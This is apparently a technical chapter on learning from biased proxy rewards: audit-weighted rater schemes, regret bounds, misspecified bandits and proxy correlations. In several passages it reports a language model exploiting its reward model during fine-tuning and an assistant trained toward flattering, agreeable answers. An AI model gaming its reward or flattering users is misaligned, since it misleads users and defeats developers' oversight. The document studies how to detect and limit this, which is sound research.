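The bound 1/(2pΔ) grows without limit as Δ shrinks, but each mistake then adds less regret. If q is the share of disputed contexts, true regret over T rounds can't exceed ΔqT. With the simpler bound 1/(pΔ), the worst case is where the two bounds are equal, at Δ = 1/√(pqT), and regret there is at most √(qT/p). For a million rounds and the same rates as before, the worst-case gap is 0.01 and regret is at most 2,000.

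No learner can do much better. A million rounds produce about 10,000 votes. If the gap is 0.005, the better style leads by 50 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Even a learner that received all 10,000 votes at the start would pick the wrong style 31% of the time. A wrong choice loses 0.005 × 200,000 = 1,000 points, so the expected regret is at least about 310.

Halving the audit rate therefore doubles the bound for a fixed gap but raises the worst-case bound by only about 41%. Ghasemi and Crowley present a lower bound that scales as 1/p as matching an upper bound that scales as 1/√p. The two match only if the gap shrinks with T, and their proof omits this step.

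### Epistemic Source Alignment

With two styles and one kind of dispute, a learner could ignore the ratings and rely on audits, but a system with thousands of situations would need far too many audits. Ghasemi and Crowley's February 2026 paper, which introduced objective decoupling, proposed an algorithm that needs fewer of them. *Epistemic Source Alignment* (ESA) uses audits only to decide which raters to believe, then learns from those raters' scores.

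All raters start with equal weight. In each round, the learner acts and every rater scores the action. With a fixed probability, typically 10%, the learner also receives an audit value z and multiplies each rater's weight by e^(−η × |score − z|), where η sets how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The training reward is the weighted average of the scores, which any standard learning algorithm can use.

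Suppose the true rewards of the assistant's two styles are 4.4 for direct answers and 3.8 for agreeable ones. Two raters in ten report these rewards honestly, and the other eight swap them. Each audit returns the true value, so an honest rater is off by 0 and a biased one by 0.6. With η = 0.5, every audit multiplies a biased rater's weight by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, before rescaling.

| Audits | Total weight of biased raters | Weighted score, direct | Weighted score, agreeable |
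|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 3.92 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 47% | 4.12 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 17% | 4.30 | 3.90 |
| 20 | 1% | 4.39 | 3.81 |

Five audits are enough to correct the order, which takes about 50 rounds at an audit rate of 10%. A larger majority of biased raters would delay this only slightly. With 98 biased raters for every two honest ones, 13 audits would be enough.

The guarantee depends on a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call *informational dominance*. Even the least accurate honest rater must, on average, be closer to the audits than the most accurate biased rater, by some margin γ. The total weight of the biased raters is then at most

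(number of biased raters / number of honest raters) × e^(−ηγn)

after n audits. The paper writes t, its symbol for time steps, in place of n, but the weights change only when an audit takes place.

### Tests with 80% biased raters

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulations, each with 80% biased raters in the main comparison.

The gridworld has 100 squares, with a goal worth +20 and lava worth −50. A square called candy is truly worth −0.1, but the biased raters score it +10. They also score lava −1 instead of −50. The audit covers only lava. Learners that used the mean or the median of the scores sought the candy, while ESA recovered a safe policy after a short period of learning which raters to trust. Lava exposes the biased raters very quickly because their scores for it are off by 49 points. With η = 0.5, a single audited step into lava multiplies their weight by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.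 At an audit rate of 10%, the learner needs ten steps into lava on average to get that audit, losing 500 points of true reward.

In the hopping-robot test, the biased raters penalise movement, and a standard learner stood still. ESA reached a speed above 2 and performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. It scored 2.13, against 0.94 for a learner that imitated the majority. One appendix describes the audit as a rough check that the robot makes progress when it exerts effort, but another lists the audit signal as the true reward. If the second description is correct, ESA received the true reward in about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps, so the test provides little evidence of how well a rough check works.

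The third test was a bandit with ten actions and ten raters over 5,000 rounds. ESA had sublinear true regret, while Dawid–Skene, which estimates reliability from agreement among raters, did no better than the plain mean. Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the share of biased raters:

| Biased raters | ESA | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Slightly more regret than the others | Very good |
| 20% | Good | Best |
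| 40% | Regret near zero | Begins to get worse |
| 60% and 80% | Good | Linear regret |
| 100% | Fails | Fails |

According to the paper, when 100% of raters are biased, ESA detects that none is reliable, reduces every weight to zero and ends up choosing at random. The algorithm as written can't do this, because it rescales the weights to add up to 1 after every audit. It would instead follow the biased raters whose ratings were closest to the audit results.

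In further runs, ESA still had sublinear regret when the audits were very noisy. Raters who adjusted their bias to keep their influence ended up almost honest. When bias spread from rater to rater through a network, ESA shifted weight to the few who remained honest.

None of the competing methods received audits, so the experiments show that audits are valuable but not that weighting raters is the best way to use them. A fairer comparison in the robot test would have included a method trained directly on the 5,000 audited rewards.

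### Raters who lie only where nobody checks

ESA solves the gridworld because the raters who lie about candy also lie about lava. A rater who reported lava correctly and lied only about candy would match every audit and keep full influence.

Such a rater could even displace the honest ones. Suppose a careful liar is off by 0.1 on average in audited situations, while honest but less careful raters are off by 0.2. With η = 0.5, the liar's weight relative to an honest rater's grows by a factor of e^(0.05) with each audit, or by a factor of about 22,000 over 200 audits.

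Ghasemi and Crowley prove that any strategic rater whose bias exceeds twice the audit's noise loses influence. The theorem assumes that the audit is an unbiased estimate of the true reward everywhere. This rules out a rater who lies only where the audit would miss it, but it conflicts with the paper's own description of audits as rough checks on a few verifiable facts.

Developers face the same problem whenever checks are easier in some areas than in others. For example, they can automatically audit an assistant's arithmetic but not its answers about politics. If audits never cover the disputed contexts, two worlds can produce the same ratings and audit results but have different best actions. True regret then grows linearly in at least one of those worlds.

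### Learning when to trust each rater

Ghasemi and Crowley designed their second algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, for raters who are honest in some contexts and biased in others. A list of numbers x describes each context, and every rater m has a trust score

1 / (1 + e^(−θₘ·x))

where θₘ is a list of weights that the learner adjusts after each audit. If a rater's score disagrees with an audit on a question that contains a mistake, the rater's trust score falls for similar questions and may stay high elsewhere. Between audits, the learner estimates the reward of each action by linear regression, giving each rater's score a weight equal to their trust score at the time. It then adds an uncertainty margin, as UCB1 does, and plays the action with the highest total.

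The number of audits required to learn the trust scores depends on how complicated the boundary between honest and biased contexts can be. The standard measure of this complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, and no other set of four points can be split in every way either, so the VC dimension of lines in a plane is 3. When each context is described by d numbers, the VC dimension of linear boundaries is d + 1.

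Ghasemi and Crowley state that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, true regret is at most

√(T × d_VC / p) + d√T + εT

The first term comes from rounds in which the learner trusts a biased rater. After t rounds the learner has about p × t audits, so by the paper's argument its trust scores are wrong in a share of contexts of order √(d_VC / (p × t)). Summing these shares over T rounds gives the first term. The second term is the usual regret from learning a linear reward. The third comes from the bias that the algorithm tolerates, since it counts a rater as honest in a context if the rater's bias there is at most ε.

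The next table uses d = 20, d_VC = 21, an audit rate of 5% and ε = 0.01.

| Term | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning whom to trust | 20,500 | 205,000 |
| Learning the rewards | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Tolerated bias | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last term is linear and eventually dominates. It often overstates the loss, because a bias of at most 0.01 on each action can reverse the order of two actions only if their true rewards differ by less than 0.02.

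### Do early mistakes wash out?

The proof divides the rounds into *leaky* ones, in which the learner relies on a biased rater, and *clean* ones. It assumes the maximum loss of 1 in each leaky round and applies a standard result on linear regression with nearly unbiased data to the clean rounds.

The algorithm, however, includes the scores from every round in its regression, because it doesn't know which rounds are leaky. Even in a clean round, it therefore chooses using estimates based partly on biased scores, so the standard result doesn't apply. Ghasemi and Crowley cite bounds for linear bandits in which corrupted data of total size C adds regret of order C√T. In the example with a million rounds, C could be about 20,500, so this would add about 20 million points, more than the number of rounds. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the first two terms of the bound.

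The problem can also occur in practice. Suppose there is one context and two answers, truly worth 0.7 and 0.5, and the margin is 1/√n for an answer whose scores have a total weight of n. While the learner still relies on the wrong raters, the better answer collects scores with a total weight of 25 and an average of 0.3, so its average plus margin is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The learner then identifies the reliable raters, and their accurate scores bring the other answer's average to 0.5. Apart from random error, that answer's average plus margin always stays slightly above 0.5, so the learner never returns to the better answer and never replaces its biased scores.

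A wider margin would bring the learner back, but the proof doesn't show how wide it has to be. Another possible repair is to recompute the regression after each audit, weighting all past scores by the current trust scores. Either change would need a new proof.

### The simulation with context-dependent raters

Ghasemi and Crowley tested CESA-LinUCB with five actions and 20 numbers per context. Their panel had two honest raters, three who reversed the reward in half of the contexts, and five who gave everything a score of about 1.

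The paper's description of this as an 80% adversarial majority exaggerates the difficulty for a learner that uses the mean, because raters who approve of everything add the same amount to each action's mean and so don't affect the ranking. Without the three context-dependent raters, the mean would rank the actions correctly everywhere, even though five of the remaining seven raters would still approve of everything.

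The median does not cancel constant approval, and it did worse than the mean in the simulation. In the contexts where three raters reverse the reward, the median rating, ignoring random error, is halfway between 1 and the larger of R and 1 − R, where R is the true reward. Actions with true rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 both get a median of 0.95, so the worst action can tie with the best.

CESA-LinUCB's true regret levelled off near 100, while using the mean or median rating led to linear regret. The algorithm learned to give the honest raters the most weight and to vary the weight of the context-dependent raters with the context. Ghasemi and Crowley also describe a learner that uses only the audits, which would show how much the ratings add, but they don't mention its performance when they discuss the results.

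The guarantee assumes that agreement with an audit identifies reliable raters more often than not. The audit returns 1 if the chosen action was good, so once the learner mostly chooses good actions, the always-approving raters agree with most audits, and the assumption is false for half of the panel. This does little harm here only because constant approval mostly cancels out.

When the audit rate was below about 1%, the algorithm did not learn which raters to trust. Results improved steeply as the rate rose to about 5%, and hardly at all beyond that. Ghasemi and Crowley consider this consistent with 1/√p, but that formula has no threshold or plateau, and raising the rate from 5% to 20% should still halve the term. The number of audits may explain the pattern better. If these runs lasted 5,000 rounds, as the paper's tests of scale did, a 1% rate gives 50 audits to fit 20 weights per rater,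 and a 5% rate gives 250. The advice to audit one interaction in twenty would then apply to runs of that length, and a lower rate could be enough for longer runs.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

An audit does not require a separate inspector. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a robot normally learns the reward of a place only by being there, so if a shower short-circuits its sensor, it has no other evidence to check the reading against. With *decoupled* feedback, the robot can also learn about a place from elsewhere, for example by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

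If at most k places corrupt what the robot observes, it can work out the true reward of any place that it can observe either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2k places. In the second case, at most k observations are wrong and the rest agree, so a majority vote gives the right answer. When k is 1, three places are enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every place meets one of these conditions, the robot learns all true rewards in finite expected time and has sublinear true regret. Their bound on that time is very loose. For four rooms and four actions, with any room at most two steps away on average, it is about 131,000 steps.

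Independent checks work when the error depends on where the observer is, as with a faulty sensor. An assistant's developers could likewise ask people outside the conversation to judge its answers, which should help if users overrate agreeable answers because they are the ones being flattered. If outsiders prefer agreeable answers too, their judgments will contain the same error. Everitt and colleagues note that a robot can't tell a world without corruption from one in which all places are corrupt in a consistent way.

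### Recovering an unseen reward from its structure

*Interaction-grounded learning* needs no audits. The learner sees a reaction to each action but doesn't know which reactions mean success. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithms with sublinear regret for settings where different users react differently.

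Suppose a listener likes one song in ten and has one reaction to songs they like and another to the rest. The learner plays songs at random and tries to guess from each reaction which song it played. One reaction always follows the same song, so it identifies that song. The other follows nine songs, so each of those has a probability of 1/9. Since the listener likes few songs, the reaction that identifies a single song must mean they liked it. The learner can now translate reactions into rewards and learn as usual. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

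The method requires rewards to be rare enough, because otherwise success and failure would be interchangeable. It also assumes that, for a given user and a given reward, the reaction doesn't depend on the action. Biased ratings violate this assumption. An unhelpful agreeable answer gets a better score than an equally unhelpful direct one, so the learner can't translate scores into rewards without knowing the bias.

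### When audits cost something

Audits take people's time. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a bandit in which the agent loses 1 point each time it asks a human about their preferences. Asking at a fixed rate therefore causes linear regret by itself. For example, auditing 5% of a million rounds would lose 50,000 points.

A learner that stops asking for good after a fixed number of questions also has linear regret, because it may have settled on the wrong action. A learner using Thompson sampling takes only actions that might be the best one. Asking a question loses a point and is never the best action, so this learner never asks and chooses among the other actions at random for ever. *Information-directed sampling* instead minimises the squared expected loss divided by the information gained, so the learner asks when the answer is informative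 enough to justify the loss. Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of this method is at most of order T^(3/4). In simulations with 16 actions, it looked closer to √T, which they conjecture is the true rate.

If the gap is known, audits can quickly become rare. In the example with Δ = 0.2, about 2 ln T / Δ² votes, or 690 for a million rounds, reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 1/T. If the gap may be arbitrarily small, a paid audit works like the spam filter's "don't know" answer, which carries a high loss, and worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3). The conjecture of √T is compatible with this because Jeon and Van Roy average over randomly drawn problems, in which very close calls are rare.

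What an audit reveals matters as much as its price. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes between checking hidden facts during a task and verifying the outcome afterwards. For a software patch, the hidden facts might be whether certain preconditions hold, while only a full test reveals whether the patch works. Wang proves that checking facts can't replace verifying outcomes, because two worlds may agree on every fact but swap success and failure. Suppose the best policy succeeds 90% of the time in each world. In at least one of them, a learner that never verifies an outcome has at least a 50% chance of ending up with a success rate at least 40 percentage points lower. Checking facts does make learning cheaper. In one set of simulations with four hidden facts, learning from outcomes alone cost 87 times as much as learning when the facts could also be checked.

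Wang also uses a way to combine a biased proxy with occasional verification. If the developers verify a random share p of outcomes, the learner trains on

proxy + (outcome − proxy) / p when there is a verification, and on the proxy otherwise

Suppose the proxy scores an answer at 0.9, the answer's true value is 0.4 and p is 5%. The training signal is 0.9 in 95% of cases and 0.9 − 0.5 × 20 = −9.1 in the rest, which averages exactly 0.4. The proxy's bias no longer affects the average, but it makes the signal noisy, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A more accurate proxy would reduce this noise.

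In one experiment, Wang fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic with a reward model that the language model could exploit. Training on the reward model alone reduced accuracy from 82% to 32%. Verifying 5% of the answers raised accuracy to 98%, as high as verifying all of them. Arithmetic suits this method because a program can verify an answer exactly.

### Scarce expert data and plentiful proxy data

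Experts can serve as the audit in fields such as medicine, education and law. Their judgements are reliable but scarce, while judgements from less qualified people are plentiful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for the plentiful data to reduce the amount of expert data needed.

Zhu and colleagues' central condition is that when the proxy policy (the answers that the less qualified judges favour) treats two questions almost alike, the expert policy does too. They also require that every pattern of answers the expert would use appears somewhere in the proxy policy, and that a few numbers are enough to describe these patterns. The learner can then find out from proxy data which questions belong together, and needs expert data only to match each group with the right answer. The proxy may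 be wrong about every question as long as these conditions hold.

The assistant's ratings fail this test. Raters favour agreeable answers whether or not the question contains a mistake, while an expert would answer the two kinds of question differently. The proxy policy treats both kinds alike, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

In a related method, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward function and repair it step by step with human preferences, because learning a reward from preferences alone requires a costly dataset. The method also relies on sound preferences, so it corrects mistakes in the written reward but not those of the people who compare the results.

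### Who audits the auditor?

Auditors also make mistakes, but random mistakes only increase the number of audits needed. If a verdict is wrong with a known probability e, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many audits. In the example with 25 audits, an error rate of 10% raises the number to about 39 and an error rate of 40% raises it to 625, while at 50% the audits provide no information.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because an auditor who shares the biased raters' taste for agreeable answers will confirm their scores, and ESA will then reduce the weight of the honest raters. The learner is in effect maximising the auditor's verdict, so the theorem on measured and true regret applies again, with that verdict as the measured reward. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude corrupted audits from their guarantees, and they regard ESA's reliance on fixed, hand-written checks as its main limitation.

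A second auditor could check the first, but the two-worlds argument also applies to the combined evidence. If the ratings and both auditors' verdicts would be the same in two worlds with different best actions, the learner can't tell which world it is in. The chain of checks has to end with something developers trust for other reasons, such as a road sensor, a calculation or a test that a program either passes or fails. When the question is whether an essay is useful or a political answer is fair, the chain ends with a person's judgement.

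## How accurate a proxy must be to keep the loss small

Developers rarely have a perfect proxy, but they may know roughly how large its errors are. The loss per round is small if the errors are small for every action, but a learner can still miss out on all the reward it could have gained if they are small only on average.

### Small errors on every action

Suppose the measured reward m(a) is within ε of the true reward v(a) for every action a. Then for every learner

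Rᵥ(T) ≤ Rₘ(T) + 2εT

The bound follows from adding up the true loss in each round. The true reward of the best action a* is at most m(a*) + ε, and the true reward of the learner's action aₜ is at least m(aₜ) − ε, so the true loss in a round is at most m(a*) − m(aₜ) + 2ε. No action has a higher measured reward than â, so m(a*) ≤ m(â), and the true loss is at most the measured loss plus 2ε.

If every average rating is within ε of the truth, a no-regret learner's true regret can still grow linearly, but with a slope of at most 2ε. When ε is 0.02 points, the learner loses at most 0.04 points per round in the long run. Over 10,000 rounds, that adds at most 400 points to its measured regret.

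A learner that used the ratings better could at best halve this slope. If two actions have the same measured reward, either one may be better by 2ε in true reward. By the two-worlds argument, any learner that relies on the ratings alone loses at least ε per round in one of the two cases.

Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change any choice, so the largest bias minus the smallest can replace 2ε. For the assistant's two styles, the biases are −0.5 and +0.4, which limits the loss to 0.9 points per round. The actual loss is 0.6, because it equals the difference in bias minus the 0.3-point lead that agreeable answers have in the ratings. For a given difference in bias, the loss is therefore largest when the ratings are almost tied.

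### Small errors on average

Suppose there are 1,000 actions. The proxy is exact on 999 of them, each worth 0.9. The last action is worthless, but the proxy scores it at 1. The proxy's average error across actions is 0.001, yet a no-regret learner settles on the worthless action and loses 0.9 in almost every round. A learner that ignored the proxy and picked at random would lose 0.0009 per round on average.

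An average error does limit the loss if the test covers every action well enough. If the test draws each action with probability at least p, then

Δ ≤ average error / p

because the errors on â and a* each count for at least p in the average. With 1,000 equally likely actions, an average error of 0.001 gives a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. To keep the loss below 0.05, the average error would have to be below 0.00005. A language model has so many possible answers that p is practically zero.

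A reward model with low training error can have the same problem. Its error is averaged over the answers in its training data, which usually come from an earlier version of the language model. An answer that the earlier version gives one time in a million adds at most 0.000001 to the average error, however badly the reward model overrates it. The new version can learn to give that answer every time. Averaging over questions does less harm, since users choose the questions and the learner chooses only the answers.

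Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, describe this as a mismatch between distributions. They study tasks with H steps in which a linear model predicts the value of every action with a small error. Even an agent that knows exactly how its actions change the environment may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H to find a good policy. Under the same assumptions, learning to predict would be easy on data from a fixed distribution. The agent's task is harder because it doesn't know in advance where its predictions must be accurate.

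### What regularisation adds

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy brings the average error back into play. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^(m(a)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference policy picks evenly among the 1,000 actions, the outcome is:

| Penalty weight β | Share of the worthless action | True loss per round |
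|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.02 | 13% | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |

Lowering β from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a mostly sound policy into an almost entirely worthless one, while the proxy's average error stays at 0.001.

For measured rewards between 0 and 1, no action's probability rises by more than a factor of e^(1/β). The average overrating under the new policy is therefore at most e^(1/β) times the average error under the reference policy. With β = 1 this factor is 2.7, so the average overrating is at most 0.0027. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which is too large to guarantee anything, although the actual loss in the table is still tiny. A low training error can guarantee a small loss under a strong penalty, but a strong penalty also limits how often the policy can give good answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

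### Overrated bad options and underrated good ones

The 2εT bound treats errors in both directions alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, separate them. For a learner that picks the action â with the highest measured reward, they prove that

v(a*) − v(â) ≤ min over a of {[v(a*) − v(a)] + [v(a) − m(a)]} + max over a of [m(a) − v(a)]

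In the first part, the first bracket is how far an action falls short of the best, and the second is how much the proxy underrates it. The last part is the most that the proxy overrates any action.

The proof takes one line. For any action a, the loss v(a*) − v(â) equals

[v(a*) − m(a)] + [m(a) − m(â)] + [m(â) − v(â)]

The middle bracket is never positive because â has the highest measured reward. The last bracket is at most the largest overrating. This holds for every a, including the one that makes the first bracket smallest.

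Underrating matters less because the first part is a minimum, so one good action that the proxy scores accurately is enough to keep it small. If 100 actions were excellent and the proxy scored 99 of them at zero, the learner could still pick the hundredth and lose nothing. The second part is a maximum, so it is small only if the proxy overrates no action by much, and a single bad action with a high score is enough to make the learner choose badly.

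For the assistant, the first part is 4.4 − 4.2 = 0.2 and the largest overrating is 0.4, which add up to the actual loss of 0.6. Buckman and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general using two options, one worth 0 and one worth 1, which the proxy both scores at 1. The bound is then 1, and so is the loss if the tie goes to the worthless option. (Their text sends the tie to the good option, which would give a loss of zero, but this is only a slip.)

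They recommend *pessimism*, which means lowering each score by a margin for uncertainty before choosing. UCB1 adds such a margin because it wants to explore, but a learner that has to choose from fixed data can't check its guesses. Suppose the score of each action is within μ(a) of its true reward, and the learner picks the action with the highest m(a) − μ(a). Then

v(â) ≥ m(â) − μ(â) ≥ m(a*) − μ(a*) ≥ v(a*) − 2μ(a*)

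so the loss is at most 2μ(a*), whatever the errors on all the other actions. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the developers know that the last score may be off by 1 and the others by at most 0.01. The worthless action then drops to 0 and the others to 0.89.

The margin has to cover the bias, however. A margin based on the number of ratings covers only random error.

### Learners that have to generalise

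With a million possible actions, a learner can't try each one, so it has to generalise from the few it has tried. In a *linear bandit*, it generalises by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of each action's d known features. The bandit is *misspecified* if this assumption is only approximately true, with an error of up to ε. In the standard setting, the learner observes the true reward plus random noise, so its model is the only source of bias. If the true reward is exactly linear but the average ratings differ from it by up to ε, the learner faces the same difficulty, because it has to fit a linear model to averages that are not quite linear.

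Fitting can enlarge the error. Suppose a learner tests four answers, each with a different feature at full strength, and then predicts the reward of a fifth answer that has all four features at half strength. The prediction is half the sum of the four observed rewards. If each of those is 0.1 above the linear model, the prediction is 0.2 too high. With 100 features, 100 such tests and a new answer that has every feature at a tenth of full strength, the prediction would be 1.0 too high. In general, with d features, errors of size ε can add up to ε√d.

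Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that a learner can keep its regret to order

√(dT log(TK)) + εT√d log T

for K actions and T rounds, and that the log T in the second term disappears if the learner knows ε. With ε = 0.01 and 100 features, the slope is then about 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.02 from the 2εT bound. With 10,000 features it would be about 1, the whole scale.

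They also show that the factor √d is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, when there are about as many actions as rounds. In a space with many dimensions, a great many actions can have feature lists that are almost unrelated to one another. Suppose there are a million such actions with 10,001 features each, and one hidden action is worth 0.48 while the rest are worth 0. A linear model can match these rewards to within ε = 0.05. The learner observes a reward of 0 until it tries the hidden action, which takes half a million attempts on average. Over a million rounds it therefore loses about 0.24 per round, more than double 2ε.

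This loss ends once the learner has found the action, unlike the loss from biased raters. The tolerable error also depends on the gap in reward between the best and second-best actions. According to *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023), total regret stays below a constant if the model's error is below roughly the gap divided by √d, where d is the number of features. If the error is larger, regret can grow linearly while there are fewer rounds than actions. With a gap of 0.3 and 100 features, the limit on the error is about 0.03.

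Even one action that fits the model badly can cause linear regret if the learner relies too much on the model. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers algorithms whose regret over T rounds is of order d√T on all truly linear problems. If there are about √T actions, such an algorithm can play inferior ones only about √T times in total, so it hardly tries some of them. If one of those is better than the linear model implies, the algorithm misses it and has linear regret. An ordinary bandit algorithm that ignored the features would have regret of order √(KT) with K actions, or about 32,000 for a thousand actions and a million rounds.

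### Errors that shrink near the best action

The linear term disappears if the proxy is more accurate for better actions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, require that for every action

|m(a) − v(a)| ≤ ρ × (v(a*) − v(a))

where ρ is below 1. The permitted error is proportional to the action's true shortfall. The next table shows what ρ = 0.5 allows.

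| True reward | Shortfall | Largest permitted error | Highest possible measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

The proxy may be wrong by 1.2 points about the worst answer, so the 2εT bound would allow a loss of 2.4 points per round. But the best answer still has the highest measured reward. Its shortfall is zero, so its measured reward is exact. Any worse answer a has a measured reward of at most v(a) + ρ × (v(a*) − v(a)), which is below v(a*) because ρ is below 1.

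The condition also limits the regret. The measured lead of a* over any action is at least 1 − ρ times the true lead, so

Rᵥ(T) ≤ Rₘ(T) / (1 − ρ)

When ρ = 0.5, true regret is at most twice measured regret. This bound does not require a measured gap δ, unlike the earlier bound for the case where â is truly best.

This holds even if the ratings of the best action a* are inexact, as long as each action's bias minus the bias on a* is at most ρ times the action's shortfall in true reward. In the example of answers P and Q with 5% biased raters, the biases differ by 0.16 and the true rewards by 0.20, so ρ is 0.8.

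Whether real proxies meet this condition depends on the kind of error they make. A rater who can't tell how bad a terrible answer is, but judges good answers carefully, meets it. The error caused by flattery violates the condition because it doesn't shrink as answers improve. If raters add 0.4 points to every agreeable answer, an agreeable answer that is 0.1 points worse than the best direct one will still be rated higher.

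A learner that fits a linear model needs a much smaller ρ. Liu and colleagues prove regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, if ρ is at most 1/(16√d), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, the model's error can be at most about 0.6% of each action's shortfall. This tolerance shrinks as the number of features grows, but it doesn't depend on the number of rounds, which improves on their result for LinUCB, the linear version of UCB1.

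### What a published correlation guarantees

Developers seldom report a proxy's largest error; they usually report the correlation between its scores and real outcomes. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) asks how much someone can lose by choosing with a proxy that has a given correlation. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, when forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

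Viola's main setting has K policies and a set of tasks. For example, the policies may be programs that control a robot, and the proxy may be a simulator that predicts their success rates. For each task, the user picks the policy with the highest score. In bandit terms, tasks are contexts and policies are actions.

A small example has three policies, three tasks and three proxies:

| Proxy | Correlation with real outcomes | Tasks on which it picks the best policy | Average loss per task |
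|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.954 | 2 of 3 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.954 | 0 of 3 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The first two proxies have the same correlation, but one causes three times the loss of the other. A proxy can have a high correlation because it predicts which tasks are easy, but that doesn't help the user choose between policies on the same task. The third proxy has a poor correlation because it gets the overall level of scores wrong from task to task, but it ranks the policies correctly within each task. If the user had to choose one policy for all three tasks by its average proxy score, however, they would pick the worst one and lose 0.2.

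The size of the possible loss follows from a budget of squared error. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, their squared deviations from the overall mean add up to at most K/4 per task. A correlation of r leaves a share 1 − r² of this total unexplained. To make the proxy prefer a policy that is worse by g, the cheapest way is to move both scores to the midpoint between them, which uses 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2 of the budget. If this happens on every task, then g²/2 can't exceed (1 − r²) × K/4, so

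g ≤ √(K × (1 − r²) / 2)

| Correlation r | Largest loss, K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.69 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The largest possible loss is 1, so a correlation that allows a loss of 1 guarantees nothing. Viola proves that, with K policies, a correlation of r allows this loss unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing once there are fifteen policies. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 with only five policies requires a correlation of about 0.9995.

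Few published correlations are that high. In four large collections, 766 of 798 correlations were too low to guarantee anything about the loss. These include all 70 correlations for reward models that choose among 32 answers to a question, where a guarantee requires a correlation above about 0.95. Eleven papers on robot evaluation report 51 correlations, none high enough to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 per task. Even the highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 0.144.

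Viola recommends also reporting the *mean maximum rank violation*, which measures how large the real gaps are between policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. If the proxy has a single top choice on each task, the average loss is at most K/2 times this value. In the example, the value is 0.044 for the first proxy and 0.133 for the second, and multiplying each by 3/2 gives that proxy's exact loss. The third proxy's value is zero even though its overall pick is bad, so developers who must choose one policy for all tasks also need each policy's average score and average real outcome.

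### Worst cases and ordinary proxies

Viola's guarantees cover every proxy with the reported correlation, including many that nobody would build, and the paper lists this as a limitation. A proxy may therefore choose well even if its correlation guarantees nothing. Where the real outcomes are public, we can compare the guarantee with how well the proxy actually chooses. In the next table, WorldGym and SIMPLER simulate robots, and AutoEval tests real robots automatically. The table's guarantees are tighter than the correlation alone would give, because they also use the published outcomes.

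| Proxy | Correlation | Largest possible loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 0.785 | 0.447 | 0.012 |
| SIMPLER, matched scenes | 0.941 | 0.335 | 0.017 |
| SIMPLER, averaged over visual variants | 0.834 | 0.498 | 0.197 |
| AutoEval's automatic scorer | 0.992 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| SIMPLER against AutoEval's real trials | 0.450 | 0.870 | 0.415 |

In eight of these eleven comparisons, the actual loss was below 0.05, although the correlation didn't guarantee a loss that small in any of them. The worst case is therefore a poor predictor of the typical loss. Relying on a proxy is still risky, because in four of the eleven, following it on each task did worse than using one policy, the one with the best average, on all tasks.

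Random errors explain part of the gap. Errors of size σ are likely to make the proxy misrank two policies only when their true rewards are within about σ of each other. When outcomes are spread out smoothly, the chance of this is proportional to σ, and each misranking loses about σ in true reward, so the expected loss is of order σ². The guarantee from the correlation falls only in proportion to σ, so it overstates the loss by a larger factor as the proxy improves. In Viola's simulations, the guarantee was 31 times the actual loss at σ = 0.08 and 180 times at σ = 0.01.

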